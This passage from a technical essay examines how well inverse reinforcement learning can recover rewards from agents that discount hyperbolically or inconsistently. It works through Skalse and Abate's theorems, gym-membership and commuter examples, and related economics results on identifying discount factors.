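The proof of the third theorem constructs the second reward by working backwards. First, we sort the states by the largest number of steps that could remain in the episode. In states where every action ends the episode, an action's value is just its reward, so we subtract $\Phi(s)$ from each reward. We then move to states one step further from the end. We have already fixed all the rewards that can follow, so we can calculate what each next state is worth to the agent and choose the reward that gives each action its required value. For the naive agent this means setting

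$$\mathbb{E}[R_2(s,a,s')] = Q_1^N(s,a) - \Phi(s) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\pi V_2^{\pi,1}(s')\Big].$$

Skalse and Abate print a plus sign before the last term, but it should be a minus sign. With $\Phi = 0$ the construction should return the original reward, but in the gym example the plus sign would change the reward for exercising from −16 to 14.

The sophisticated version replaces the maximum with the value of the canonical policy, $V_2^{\pi_c,1}(s')$. This policy is the same under both rewards, because lowering every action value in a state by the same amount does not change which actions are best or which are tied. A naive agent's later choices also stay the same, but its plans can change, so we have to recompute what it would plan to do after an action before setting the reward for that action.

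The method works because no state can occur twice in an episode, so changing the rewards in an earlier state never affects the values already fixed in later states.

### Two rivals for the gym-goer

In the gym example, where $d(t) = 1/(1+t)$, let $\Phi$ be 30 in the state after exercising and zero elsewhere. The reward for enjoying the benefits becomes 30 − 30 = 0. Exercising was worth −16 + 15 = −1, and since the reward that follows it is now zero, its own reward must be −1 to keep that value.

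The two agents differ in the last step. Under the original reward, the naive agent values buying at 1, because it intends to exercise. Under the new reward, exercising is worth −1/2 viewed from the start and going home is worth 0, so the agent intends to go home after buying. Buying must therefore have a reward of 1 to keep its value at 1. The sophisticated agent expects to go home after buying under either reward, so the reward for buying stays at −1.

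| Reward for | Original | Naive agent's rival | Sophisticated agent's rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 | −1 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next table gives the value of every action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the agent expects to follow.

| Action | Naive, original | Naive, rival | Sophisticated, original | Sophisticated, rival |
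|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | −1 + 2 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | −1 + 0 = −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| Go home at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exercise after buying | −16 + 15 = −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 | −16 + 15 = −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| Go home after buying | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Only the last row differs within each pair, and the agent has no choice to make in that state. Each agent therefore chooses the same way under its rival reward as under the original. With $\lambda = 1$, the naive agent still buys 73 per cent of the time and the sophisticated agent 27 per cent.

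The original reward describes someone who wants to be fit but fails to follow through. If this person is naive, they make the same choices as someone who enjoys signing up for gyms, slightly dislikes exercise and gets nothing out of being fit. The second person's best plan at the start is to buy the membership and go home, and they still prefer to go home after buying it. So the observer cannot tell from these choices whether the person has a self-control problem.

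If the person who wants to be fit is sophisticated, they do not pay the gym fee because they know they would not go. Their choices then look like those of someone who has no interest in gyms and dislikes both the fee and the exercise.

A friend who wants to help would need to know which reward is right. Suppose the naive person has bought a membership and the friend can make them go to the gym. By the person's initial preferences, doing so raises the outcome's value from −1 to 1 under the original reward, but lowers it from 1 to 0.5 under the rival reward.

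### What the price of a membership reveals

There are many rivals between and beyond these two pairs. Suppose we fix the reward for going home at zero in both states and let the benefits have any reward $e$. To fit the agent's choices, exercising must then have a reward of $-1 - e/2$. For the sophisticated agent, the reward for buying is −1 whatever $e$ is. For the naive agent, it is

$$1 - \max\big(0,\ e/12 - 1/2\big).$$

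The maximum is over two options after buying, going home and exercising, both valued from the start. At the time of buying, the naive agent intends to exercise only if $e$ is more than 6. The reward for buying is therefore 1 when $e$ is 6 or less, and it falls by $1/12$ for each unit that $e$ rises above 6.

This matters if the observer knows something about the fee. Suppose we know that nobody enjoys buying a membership and that the fee amounts to a reward of −1. If the agent is naive, the formula gives $e = 30$, and we can recover the whole original reward. A naive person buys because of what they intend to do later, so we can infer from the purchase how much they value the benefits. If the agent is sophisticated, we can't infer anything about $e$ from the fee. The benefits could be worth 30, with a reward for exercising of −16, or 3,000, with a reward for exercising of −1,501.

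Under the formula for the naive agent, the average of two rewards that fit its choices perfectly may not fit them. For example, averaging the original reward and the naive rival gives rewards of 0 for buying, −8.5 for exercising and 15 for the benefits. Exercising after buying is still worth −1, but buying is worth −4.25 + 5 = 0.75 instead of 1, so the agent buys 68 per cent of the time instead of 73. An algorithm that averages over all the rewards that fit a naive agent can therefore return one that does not. For an entropy-regularised or sophisticated agent, every weighted average of rewards that fit its choices also fits them.

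### Why there is no general formula

Ordinary shaping has a formula because an exponential discounter's action values satisfy a one-step recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\star(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\max_b Q^\star(s',b)\big].$$

If every action value in the next state falls by $\Phi(s')$, the last term falls by $\gamma\Phi(s')$. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward cancels this fall and lowers the value of the current action by $\Phi(s)$. The calculation does not use the transition probabilities, so the same formula works in every environment.

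Skalse and Abate point out that $Q^N$ and $Q^S$ generally satisfy no such recursion. For the naive agent, the action values in the next state do not determine what that state is worth from one step earlier. In the gym example, the two actions after buying are worth 0 and −1 under both the original reward and its rival, but from the start, the agent values what follows the purchase at 2 under the original and at 0 under the rival.

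Economists meet the same obstacle when they solve for the behaviour of time-inconsistent consumers. In continuous time, *Consumption and Portfolio Rules for Time-Inconsistent Investors* (2009) uses a separate equation for each moment at which a naive investor replans. The equation for a sophisticated decision-maker in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) contains an integral along the whole path that the decision-maker will later follow. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is simpler because, after the first step, each further step of delay shrinks the weight on a reward by the same factor. *Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2024) shows that an agent who can commit to a plan then needs only two linked value functions. One gives the plan's value now, and the other gives its later value to an exponential discounter.

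To see what goes wrong with the ordinary formula, suppose the benefits of exercise are worth 36 instead of 30. Exercising after the purchase is then worth −16 + 18 = 2, so even a sophisticated agent follows through, and buying is worth −1 − 8 + 12 = 3. Now let $\Phi$ be 36 after exercising, which removes the benefits. Exercising needs an extra 18 to keep its value, which raises its reward from −16 to 2. At the start, however, the agent values the lost benefits at 36/3 = 12 and the extra reward for exercising at only 18/2 = 9, so buying needs an extra 3, which raises its reward from −1 to 2.

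The extra 3 is $36\,(d(2) - d(1)^2) = 36\,(1/3 - 1/4)$. Under exponential discounting, $d(2) - d(1)^2 = \gamma^2 - \gamma\cdot\gamma = 0$, so changing a state's potential affects only the rewards for entering and leaving that state. If we used the ordinary formula with $\gamma = d(1) = 1/2$, the reward for buying would stay at −1, and the agent would buy half the time instead of 95 per cent.

For a sophisticated agent with $d(t) = 1/(1+t)$, we can continue this calculation and write out the whole change:

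$$R_2(s,a) = R_1(s,a) - \Phi(s) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\Phi(s') + \tfrac{1}{12}\Phi(s'') + \tfrac{1}{24}\Phi(s''') + \dots\Big].$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is again the average over next states, and $s'$, $s''$ and $s'''$ are the states that follow if the agent takes $a$ and then follows the canonical policy. The coefficients $c_1, c_2, \dots$ come from the discount function through

$$c_n = d(n) - \sum_{j=1}^{n-1} d(n-j)\,c_j.$$

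Under exponential discounting, $c_1 = \gamma$ and every later coefficient is zero, which is ordinary shaping. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, $c_1 = b\delta$ and each later coefficient is $(1-b)\delta$ times the one before. With $b = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.95$, the first three coefficients are 0.665, 0.190 and 0.054.

This formula is less useful than the ordinary one because we have to know where the agent will go after the next state, which depends on the transition probabilities and the agent's own choices. The naive agent's plans may also change when we change the rewards, so for that agent we have to repeat the backward calculation for each $\Phi$.

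As a result, two rewards can be indistinguishable in one environment and easy to tell apart in another. Suppose a gym contract now obliges every new member to exercise rather than go home. For the sophisticated agent, buying is then worth 1 under the original reward and −1.5 under its rival, so the agent buys 73 per cent of the time under the original and 18 per cent under the rival. The naive agent buys 73 per cent of the time under the original reward and 62 per cent under its rival. An exponential discounter would still behave identically under a reward and its shaped version with the contract in place.

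The contract is informative because it removes the conflict between the person's earlier and later preferences. It gives a sophisticated person who wants to be fit a reason to join, and one with no interest in gyms a new reason not to. The contrast is smaller for the naive person, who already expected to follow their plan.

### The number of free parameters

Naive and sophisticated agents leave one free number for each state, as an entropy-regularised agent does, because we can choose $\Phi$ freely in every state and each $\Phi$ gives a different reward. The gym example has five rewards, one for each action in each state. The agent's two binary choices give two numbers, so three remain free. Setting the reward for going home to zero in both states fixes two of these and leaves $e$ free.

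Time-inconsistency therefore changes which rewards the observer cannot tell apart, without adding to the number of unknowns. Ordinary shaping preserves the ranking of all plans from a given start, but naive and sophisticated shaping preserve only the agent's choices in the observed environment. In the gym example, the best plan from the start is to buy and exercise under the original reward, to buy and go home under the naive rival, and to go home at once under the sophisticated rival.

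### Why the resolute case is open

A resolute agent's choices in a state can depend on when it gets there. Two rewards produce the same noisy resolute policy exactly when their action values differ by some function $\Phi(s,t)$ of state and time. Skalse and Abate could not extend their construction to this case because an arbitrary $\Phi(s,t)$ may require different rewards in the same state at different times, and the reward function cannot depend on time.

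The observer benefits from this restriction. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 one step later, in a state it can reach either at the start or after two steps. A rival reward pays 1.5 immediately for waiting and nothing later. At the start, taking the 2 is better than waiting by 0.5 under both rewards. After two steps, the resolute agent gives the present a weight of 1/3 and the next step a weight of 1/4, so taking the 2 is worse by 0.08 under the original reward and better by 0.17 under the rival.

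| Agent and time (λ = 1) | Takes the 2, original reward | Takes the 2, rival reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive or sophisticated, at any time | 62% | 62% |
| Resolute, at the start | 62% | 62% |
| Resolute, after two steps | 48% | 54% |

A few hundred observations of the resolute agent at the later time would usually distinguish the two rewards. With the exact probabilities, the observer can recover the differences in immediate reward and in next-step reward, because the two times provide two equations. Skalse and Abate's full version of this environment has five states, so naive or sophisticated choices leave five free numbers, while resolute choices leave four.

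This works for the same reason that observing two agents with different patience does. For the resolute agent, the next step counts half as much as the present at the start and three quarters as much after two steps, so the observer sees the same agent act with two effective discount factors. An observer who pools the choices from both times loses this information. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) describes a related mistake in a 2019 attempt to bring hyperbolic discounting into deep reinforcement learning, which did not account for the need for time-dependent policies.

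We can go some way towards describing the ambiguity in general. With the corrected weight $d(t)$ on the immediate reward, the resolute action values do satisfy a one-step recursion, as long as we keep track of time:

$$Q^R(s,t,a) = d(t)\,R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_b Q^R(s',t+1,b)\Big].$$

The argument for ordinary shaping then shows that two rewards produce the same resolute behaviour exactly when some function $\Phi$, zero at the end of the episode, satisfies

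$$R_2(s,a) - R_1(s,a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s',t+1)] - \Phi(s,t)}{d(t)}$$

for every time $t$ at which the agent can be in state $s$. The left-hand side does not depend on $t$, so the right-hand side must not depend on it either. For a given environment this is a system of linear equations, and a computer can count its free solutions.

There is no general account of how large the set of indistinguishable rewards is or which features of an environment shrink it. Neither Skalse's thesis nor any later paper appears to have settled the question for resolute agents.

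In some environments the resolute agent reveals no more than the others. In the gym example, the agent can reach each state at only one time, so the condition never restricts $\Phi$ and three numbers remain free. Removing the benefits then gives a rival with rewards of −1 for buying, 4 for exercising and 0 for the rest. A resolute person who puts up with exercise for its benefits looks like someone who enjoys exercising. To learn more, the observer needs an environment in which routes of different lengths lead to the same state.

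The observer also has to assume that the reward stays the same throughout the episode, as with an exponential discounter who faces a deadline. If the reward for waiting could change between the start and the third step, a suitable reward could produce any shift $\Phi(s,t)$, and the observer would learn nothing by comparing the two times. For example, someone who waits more readily later in the day may be sticking to a plan or may mind waiting less by then.

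## Using a learned reward under a different discount function

An observer who has inferred a reward from someone's choices may want to use it to work out what that person should do, or what a more patient person with the same wants would do. If the person discounts exponentially, this is safe as long as $\gamma$ and the environment stay the same, because Skalse shows that all the rewards that fit the person's noisy choices rank all policies in the same order, so the same policy is best under each. Skalse and Abate prove two theorems about changing the discount function between learning the reward and using it.

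### Two theorems

Let $f_{d}(R)$ be the policy of a noisy agent with discount function $d$ and reward $R$. The agent can be resolute, naive or sophisticated. Let $g$ be another decision model from the same family, possibly of a different type and with a different temperature. Both theorems conclude that for every reward $R_1$ there is a reward $R_2$ such that

$$f_{d_1}(R_1) = f_{d_1}(R_2) \quad\text{but}\quad g_{d_2}(R_1) \neq g_{d_2}(R_2).$$

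The two rewards explain the first agent's choices equally well but predict different choices for the second agent. Both theorems also have a version in which the second agent is a perfectly optimal exponential discounter and the two rewards have different optimal policies under $\gamma$.

The first theorem, Theorem 8 in the paper, applies if $d_1$ and $d_2$ differ at any delay that could occur within an episode, but it only guarantees that the problem arises in some environment. Theorem 9 covers nearly every environment, but it requires the discount functions to differ at a delay of one step ($d_1(1) \neq d_2(1)$). The environment only has to be non-trivial, which means that the agent's action in at least one state affects the probability of reaching some non-terminal state next.

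Hyperbolic discounting with $k=1$ and exponential discounting with $\gamma=0.5$ fall between the two theorems, because both give the next step a weight of 1/2 and differ only after that. In the gym example, a sophisticated hyperbolic agent expects to go home after buying, so it never looks more than one step ahead along its expected path. Every reward that fits its choices therefore gives the same prediction for an exponential discounter with $\gamma=0.5$, which would also go home at once. Theorem 8 implies that these rewards would give different predictions in other environments.

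### The chain

The proof of Theorem 8 uses an environment where the agent has a real choice only at the start, when it can either end the episode or enter a chain of states that it must follow to the end. To build the second reward, we add $x$ to the reward for ending the episode at once, and $x/d_1(t)$ to the reward at step $t$ of the chain. At the start, an agent with discount function $d_1$ values the delayed addition at $d_1(t) \times x/d_1(t) = x$, so both options improve equally and its choice probabilities stay the same. An agent with discount function $d_2$ values the delayed addition at $x\,d_2(t)/d_1(t)$, which differs from $x$ whenever $d_1(t) \neq d_2(t)$.

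With $d_1(t) = 1/(1+t)$, $t=4$ and $x=1$, we add 1 to the immediate reward and 5 to the delayed one. The hyperbolic agent's choice doesn't change, because it values the delayed 5 at 1. An exponential discounter with $\gamma=0.9$ values the delayed 5 at 3.28, so entering the chain becomes more attractive by 2.28. Since $x$ can be any number, positive or negative, we can make the exponential discounter prefer either option.

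(The construction divides by $d_1(t)$, so it needs a different step for an agent that ignores everything beyond some horizon. In that case we can add a reward beyond the horizon, where the first agent takes no notice of it.)

Suppose a hyperbolic agent with $\lambda=1$ takes the immediate reward 60 per cent of the time. The observer can infer that the immediate reward minus a fifth of the delayed reward is about 0.4. Rewards of 2 now and 8 later fit this, and so do rewards of 0.5 now and 0.5 later. At $\gamma=0.9$, the best choice is to wait in the first case and to take the immediate reward in the second.

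For any pair of rewards that fits these choices, waiting is better at $\gamma=0.9$ if the delayed reward is above 0.88. An observer who knew from another source that the delayed reward was at least 1 could therefore recommend waiting without knowing its exact value. The theorem concerns an observer who allows every possible reward, and modest outside knowledge may be enough to decide between two policies even when it leaves the reward uncertain.

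### Nearly every environment

The proof of Theorem 9 uses a version of potential shaping. We first choose a state $c$ that the agent can steer towards or away from, and that it cannot reach from any other such state. A state like this always exists in a non-trivial episodic environment, because no state can occur twice. We then add $x$ to every reward for entering $c$ and subtract $x/d_1(1)$ from every reward for leaving it.

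A naive or sophisticated agent about to enter $c$ gains $x$ immediately and loses $d_1(1) \times x/d_1(1) = x$ one step later, so the changes cancel. In $c$, all actions become worse by the same amount, so the agent's choice does not change. In earlier states the changes may not cancel, but the agent there cannot control whether it moves to a state from which it could still reach $c$ later. All its actions therefore shift by the same amount. If we replace $d_1(1)$ with a different one-step weight $d_2(1)$, the changes no longer cancel just before $c$, where the agent can choose whether to enter it.

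In the gym example, $c$ is the state after buying the membership. With $d_1(1)=1/2$ and $x=12$, the reward for buying rises from −1 to 11. The rewards for exercising and for going home after buying each fall by 24, to −40 and −24. All three types of hyperbolic agent choose exactly as before under these rewards. For an exponential discounter with $\gamma=0.9$, however, the value of the plan to buy and exercise falls from 8.9 to −0.7, so that agent would go home at once.

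For resolute agents the proof works only if the agent enters $c$ on the first step of the episode, as it does here. If it enters $c$ at time $t$, the change in the value of entering is

$$d_1(t)\,x - d_1(t+1)\,\frac{x}{d_1(1)}.$$

Under hyperbolic discounting with $k=1$ and $t=1$, the discrepancy is $x/2 - 2x/3 = -x/6$. The printed definition of the resolute action values gives the immediate reward a weight of 1 at every time, so under that definition the discrepancy is $x/3$ instead.

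The theorem is false for resolute agents. In the earlier example of a choice between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 one step later, an observer can infer both rewards from a resolute hyperbolic agent's choices, because the observer sees the agent choose at two different times. Every reward that fits these choices therefore implies the same choice under any other discount function. At $\gamma=0.9$, for example, waiting is better because the later reward is worth 2.7, which is more than 2.

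The theorem can also fail when the second agent is resolute. If a resolute hyperbolic agent with $k=1$ makes its only choice one step into the episode, and that choice affects rewards at that step and the next, it gives them weights of 1/2 and 1/3, so the later reward counts two-thirds as much as the earlier one. A naive agent with $d_1(1)=2/3$ gives the later reward the same relative weight. Its choices are therefore enough to predict the resolute agent's, even though the two discount functions differ at a delay of one step.

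The conference version by Skalse and Abate states the theorem for all three types without proof. The theorem does hold when both agents are naive or sophisticated. It also holds when the first agent is naive or sophisticated and the second discounts exponentially. Theorem 8 holds for all three types because the agent has a real choice only at the first step of the chain.

### What the theorems blame on hyperbolic discounting

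Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning cannot "identify the correct optimal policy" from observations of an agent that discounts non-exponentially. The ambiguity becomes harmful because the discount function changes, although their wording suggests that non-exponential discounting is the cause. Both theorems also apply when the two agents discount exponentially with different values of $\gamma$. A non-exponential agent requires a change of discount function only if we have already decided that the correct policy uses exponential discounting.

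Skalse proves the exponential case separately. He measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. If the observed agent discounts with $\gamma_1$ and we apply the reward with any other $\gamma_2$, then for any observed policy, we can find two rewards that both fit it and whose distance is as close to 1 as we like. This holds however close $\gamma_2$ is to $\gamma_1$, because $x$ can be large enough to outweigh everything else in the reward.

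For a given decision, the size of the change in $\gamma$ still matters. The original commuter has $\gamma=0.9$ and prefers walking to the bus stop over cycling. A reward of −8 for walking, 3.8 for the bus and −0.2 for the taxi fits the original choices equally well, but implies that someone with the same reward and $\gamma=0.5$ would cycle. These values are not extreme, whereas the same reversal at $\gamma=0.89$ would need a reward of about −131 for walking and about 140 for the bus. An observer who could rule out rewards that extreme could conclude that someone with $\gamma=0.89$ would still walk.

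The theorems don't cover the case where the discount function stays the same and only the agent's way of planning changes. This case matters if we want to help a naive person carry out their original plan. As we saw, a naive gym-goer who wants to be fit makes the same choices as one who only enjoys signing up, but only the one who wants to be fit plans to exercise.

A naive agent values its actions in each state as a resolute agent would if the episode began there. An observer sees only the first step of each plan, because the agent replans before taking the second. Both gym-goers intend to buy, but their behaviour doesn't show what they intend to do afterwards.

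The same choices also do not show what a naive person would do if they came to understand their own changes of mind. Under the original reward, a sophisticated gym-goer would buy the membership 27 per cent of the time. Under the rival reward, buying is worthwhile even for someone who never exercises, so a sophisticated person would buy 73 per cent of the time, just like a naive one. Knowing the exact discount function does not help with either question.

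### Which policy is correct?

If the way someone discounts is part of what they value, we have no reason to replace it with $\gamma$. The theorems then do not apply, but we still have to decide whether to follow the gym-goer's earlier or later preference.

The conflict between the two preferences does not show which one is mistaken. People often favour the first plan because it is made before the effort is immediate, and because some people pay for ways to bind themselves to it. But a person planning ahead may underrate the effort because their later self will have to make it, while the later preference is formed when the person is actually tired.

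Many economists instead treat present bias as an error to remove. Under the long-run criterion, which O'Donoghue and Rabin used in their work on procrastination, we judge someone's choices as that person would have judged them in an earlier period with no decision to make. All the rewards are in the future from that period, so under quasi-hyperbolic discounting the factor $b$ multiplies them all equally and drops out, which leaves exponential discounting with factor $\delta$.

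Theorem 9 covers this change because the observed person weights the next step by $b\delta$, while the criterion weights it by $\delta$. Adding $x$ to the rewards for entering a state and subtracting $x/(b\delta)$ from the rewards for leaving it changes the long-run value of entering by $x(1 - 1/b)$, or about $-0.43x$ when $b=0.7$. A naive or sophisticated person's choices therefore do not determine which policy is best by the long-run criterion, even if the observer knows $b$ and $\delta$.

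A hyperbolic discounter has no constant long-run rate that could play the part of $\delta$. Skalse and Abate prove in an appendix that if one policy has a higher expected total reward than another without any discounting, a hyperbolic discounter who compares them from far enough in advance prefers the same one. So does an exponential discounter with $\gamma$ close enough to 1. To see why, multiply the hyperbolic weights $1/(1+k(n+t))$ by $1+kn$, which does not affect any comparison. The result is

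$$\frac{1+kn}{1+k(n+t)},$$

which approaches 1 for every $t$ as the distance $n$ grows. Because episodes end, the total value then approaches the undiscounted total.

For example, suppose exercising has a reward of −16 and leads to benefits of 18 one step later. Without discounting, exercising is worth 2. A hyperbolic discounter with $k=1$ wants to exercise only when judging it more than 7 steps in advance, and an exponential discounter wants to only if $\gamma$ is above 0.89. The required distance depends on the rewards, so no single distance works for every decision.

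This gives a reason to regard undiscounted reward as a hyperbolic person's long-run standard, though not a very strong one. From far enough away, any preference for an earlier reward over a later one shrinks, even if the person has good reasons for it. The result also depends on the shape of the discount curve. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter who looks far ahead still discounts by $\delta$ at each step. At $\delta=0.95$, a reward 50 steps after another has 8 per cent of its weight, however far away both are. Both kinds of discounting can explain the same reversal between $100 and $110, so we cannot use that reversal to choose a long-run standard.

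In 2009, Bernheim and Rangel proposed an approach that does not require us to decide which self is right. They count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. If the person's choice depends on when we ask, the two options remain unranked. The analyst may exclude some choices, but only with evidence from outside the choices themselves, such as evidence that the person misunderstood the options.

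Suppose the gym-goer could choose between binding plans, and their choices were free of noise. At the start, they would choose buying a membership and exercising over going home at once, and going home at once over buying a membership they would not use. Both rankings are unambiguous, because going home at once is no longer an option after the purchase. But the person's choice between exercising and going home after buying depends on when we ask, so this approach leaves those two outcomes unranked. We can therefore conclude that the naive person was wrong to pay for a membership they did not use, but not whether a friend should drag them to the gym. The approach also requires data on choices between binding plans, which we cannot get by observing a naive person's ordinary behaviour.

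To compare these standards, we use the family of rewards that fit the gym-goer's choices when going home is worth nothing. As before, the benefits can have any value $e$, and the other rewards adjust to keep the choices the same. The table gives the values of $e$ for which the best policy is to buy the membership and exercise.

| Standard | Naive person | Sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own plan at the start | above 6 | above 18 |
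| Exponential discounting, γ = 0.9 | above 2.5 | above 5.3 |
| No discounting | above 2 | above 4 |

All three standards favour exercise if $e$ is 30, and none does if it is 0. They disagree only at some values in between, such as $e=5$ for a naive person. Because every standard in the table depends on $e$, finding out roughly how much the person gets from being fit would often be more useful in this example than settling which kind of discounting is correct.

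### Predictions that survive

An observer may not need to identify the reward if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer to the observer's question. The economists Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues worked out when, in models of repeated choice, a prediction about changed circumstances is identified even though the payoffs are not. The people and firms in these models discount exponentially, and random shocks to their payoffs make their choices noisy. Under the usual assumption about the shocks, their choice probabilities match those of an entropy-regularised agent.

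For that agent, the condition follows from potential shaping. Two rewards that fit the old choices differ by $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$. A prediction still holds after a change in circumstances if the change turns every such difference into a shaping term for the new problem. Paying the agent a known amount for an action meets this condition because it adds the same amount to both rewards and leaves their difference unchanged. Removing an action also meets it, because the rewards for the remaining actions still differ by a shaping term. But doubling the reward for one action doubles the difference for that action only, and the result is generally not a shaping term.

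Changing the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma'$ causes a similar problem. We can write the difference between the rewards as

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s) = \big(\gamma'\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)\big) + (\gamma-\gamma')\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')].$$

The first bracket is a shaping term at the new discount factor and does not affect behaviour, but the last term does if the agent's actions influence its next state.

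The next table applies this to an entropy-regularised commuter with $\lambda=4$ and $\gamma=0.9$, who walks to the bus stop on 65 per cent of mornings. It compares predictions from the original reward and from the shaped reward, which uses potentials of 2 at home and 10 at the stop.

| Change | Walks to the stop, original reward | Walks to the stop, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the bus rises by 2 | 73% | 73% |
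| No buses | 37% | 37% |
| Reward for the bus doubles (becomes more negative) | 52% | 38% |
| γ falls to 0.5 | 71% | 87% |

To make the first prediction, the observer must know the change in units of reward. If the bus company cuts the fare by a pound, the observer must also know how much a pound matters to the commuter. An observer who knows this and the fare can handle a percentage change just as easily. The problem in the third row comes from doubling an unknown quantity that includes everything the commuter likes and dislikes about the bus.

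These guarantees do not carry over to time-inconsistent agents. A known payment can separate rewards that were previously indistinguishable, as removing an option did in the earlier gym contract example. Suppose someone pays the gym-goer enough to raise the reward for exercising by 2. A sophisticated person with the original reward would now exercise after buying the membership, and would buy it 88 per cent of the time. With the rival reward, they would also exercise after buying, but would buy only 38 per cent of the time because they get no later benefits.

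If the payment is only 0.5, the sophisticated person still expects to go home after buying under either reward, so the prediction remains 27 per cent for both. In general, a sophisticated person's response to a known payment is predictable as long as the payment does not change which of their later actions is best. Under the original reward, a naive person plans to exercise and collect even this small payment, so they buy 78 per cent of the time instead of 73. Under the rival reward, they plan to go home, so the payment does not affect whether they buy.

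An observer can use this failure of prediction as a test by making the payment and watching what the person does. With the larger payment, a few dozen observations of a sophisticated person's choice at the start would usually show whether they wanted to be fit.

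## Learning the discount function together with the reward

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the person discounts. In practice the observer has to learn this too, usually from the same choices used to infer the reward.

### What behaviour alone can show

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without assuming any decision model. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is the decision model, which they call a planner. A pair fits if $p(R)$ is the person's policy. The observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly.

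Every reward function is compatible with the observed policy, because some planner returns that policy for any reward function it is given. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three degenerate planner-reward pairs, shown here for a commuter who takes the bus.

| Planner | Reward | The commuter, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and takes the bus anyway |
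| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the commuter takes, 0 for the rest | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the commuter takes, 0 for the rest | Hates what they do and always picks the worst option |

Suppose $(p, R)$ is the account we would endorse, and let $-p$ be the planner that reverses the sign of any reward before passing it to $p$. Then $(-p, -R)$ gives the same policy as $(p, R)$ in every environment, so we cannot tell the two apart by watching the person in new circumstances. Asking the person doesn't settle it either, because their answers are also behaviour that an account has to explain.

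The ambiguity could make a machine that acts on the person's behalf perform badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. They use it to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret (the value it loses by not acting optimally) at least half the largest possible.

A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Take the simplest pair that fits. A short program can apply its planner to its reward to get the policy, and another can turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. If these steps take at most $c$ bits in total, each degenerate pair is within $c$ bits of the simplest pair. The negated pair is likewise within a few bits of the pair it negates. (The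 value of $c$ depends on the programming language, and the argument assumes a language in which these steps are short.)

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the pair we would endorse is less simple. It would have to specify the size of every bias in every situation, including how much more an irrelevant number sways people's bids for chocolate than their bids for wine. People's judgements of what is irrational also vary between cultures and from one occasion to the next, so choosing one judgement adds information that the policy doesn't contain.

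Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that this conjecture is the weak step. A person's policy is enormously complex, and the shortest program for it might use something like the person's real wants and habits of thought. The endorsed pair would then be hardly more complex than the policy. He also pointed out that a parallel argument would rule out using simplicity to separate the laws of physics from the conditions they act on.

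The reply is a fair objection to the degenerate pairs but a weaker one to the negated pair. A few bits can matter, since under a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit, a pair that is ten bits shorter gets about a thousand times the weight. But the theorem limits only the difference in length between the two pairs and does not show which is shorter. A program that minimises penalties need not be longer than one that maximises rewards.

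Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which cannot be learned from observation. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

### Taste shocks and the soft Bellman equation

Economists who study repeated choices fix nearly all of the planner model by assumption and leave only a few numbers unknown. In their dynamic discrete choice model, the person sees a taste shock $\varepsilon_a$ for each action $a$ in every period and picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon_a$. For a commuter, the shocks might stand for rain, a late start or sore legs. The observer never sees the shocks but knows their distribution, which is usually Gumbel (type-1 extreme-value) and independent across actions and periods.

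We can now show why this person behaves exactly like an entropy-regularised agent. A Gumbel shock with mean zero and scale $\lambda$ is below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x/\lambda-\kappa})$, where $\kappa \approx 0.577$. The best total is below $x$ if every total is, so we multiply the probabilities:

$$\prod_a \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-Q(s,a))/\lambda-\kappa}\big) = \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-M)/\lambda-\kappa}\big), \qquad M = \lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

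The best total is therefore another Gumbel variable, whose mean $M$ is the soft value from the soft Bellman equation. To get the choice probabilities, suppose $Q(s,a)$ rises by a tiny amount. The best total rises by the same amount if the person was going to choose $a$, and otherwise stays the same. The probability of choosing $a$ is therefore the derivative of $M$ with respect to $Q(s,a)$, which gives the softmax rule.

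The entropy bonus also has a more natural meaning, since it equals the average taste shock of the action the person chooses. An extra option is valuable because it will sometimes be the best one that day. On this reading, someone who takes a taxi one morning in ten is not making a mistake, because the taxi is the best option on those mornings. Choice data cannot distinguish this person from a careless person with the same choice probabilities.

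### Every discount factor fits

Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that choices in this model do not identify the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord (2019) restate the result in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*: if the reward of one reference action is fixed at zero in every state, then for each $\gamma \in [0, 1)$ exactly one reward function reproduces the choices.

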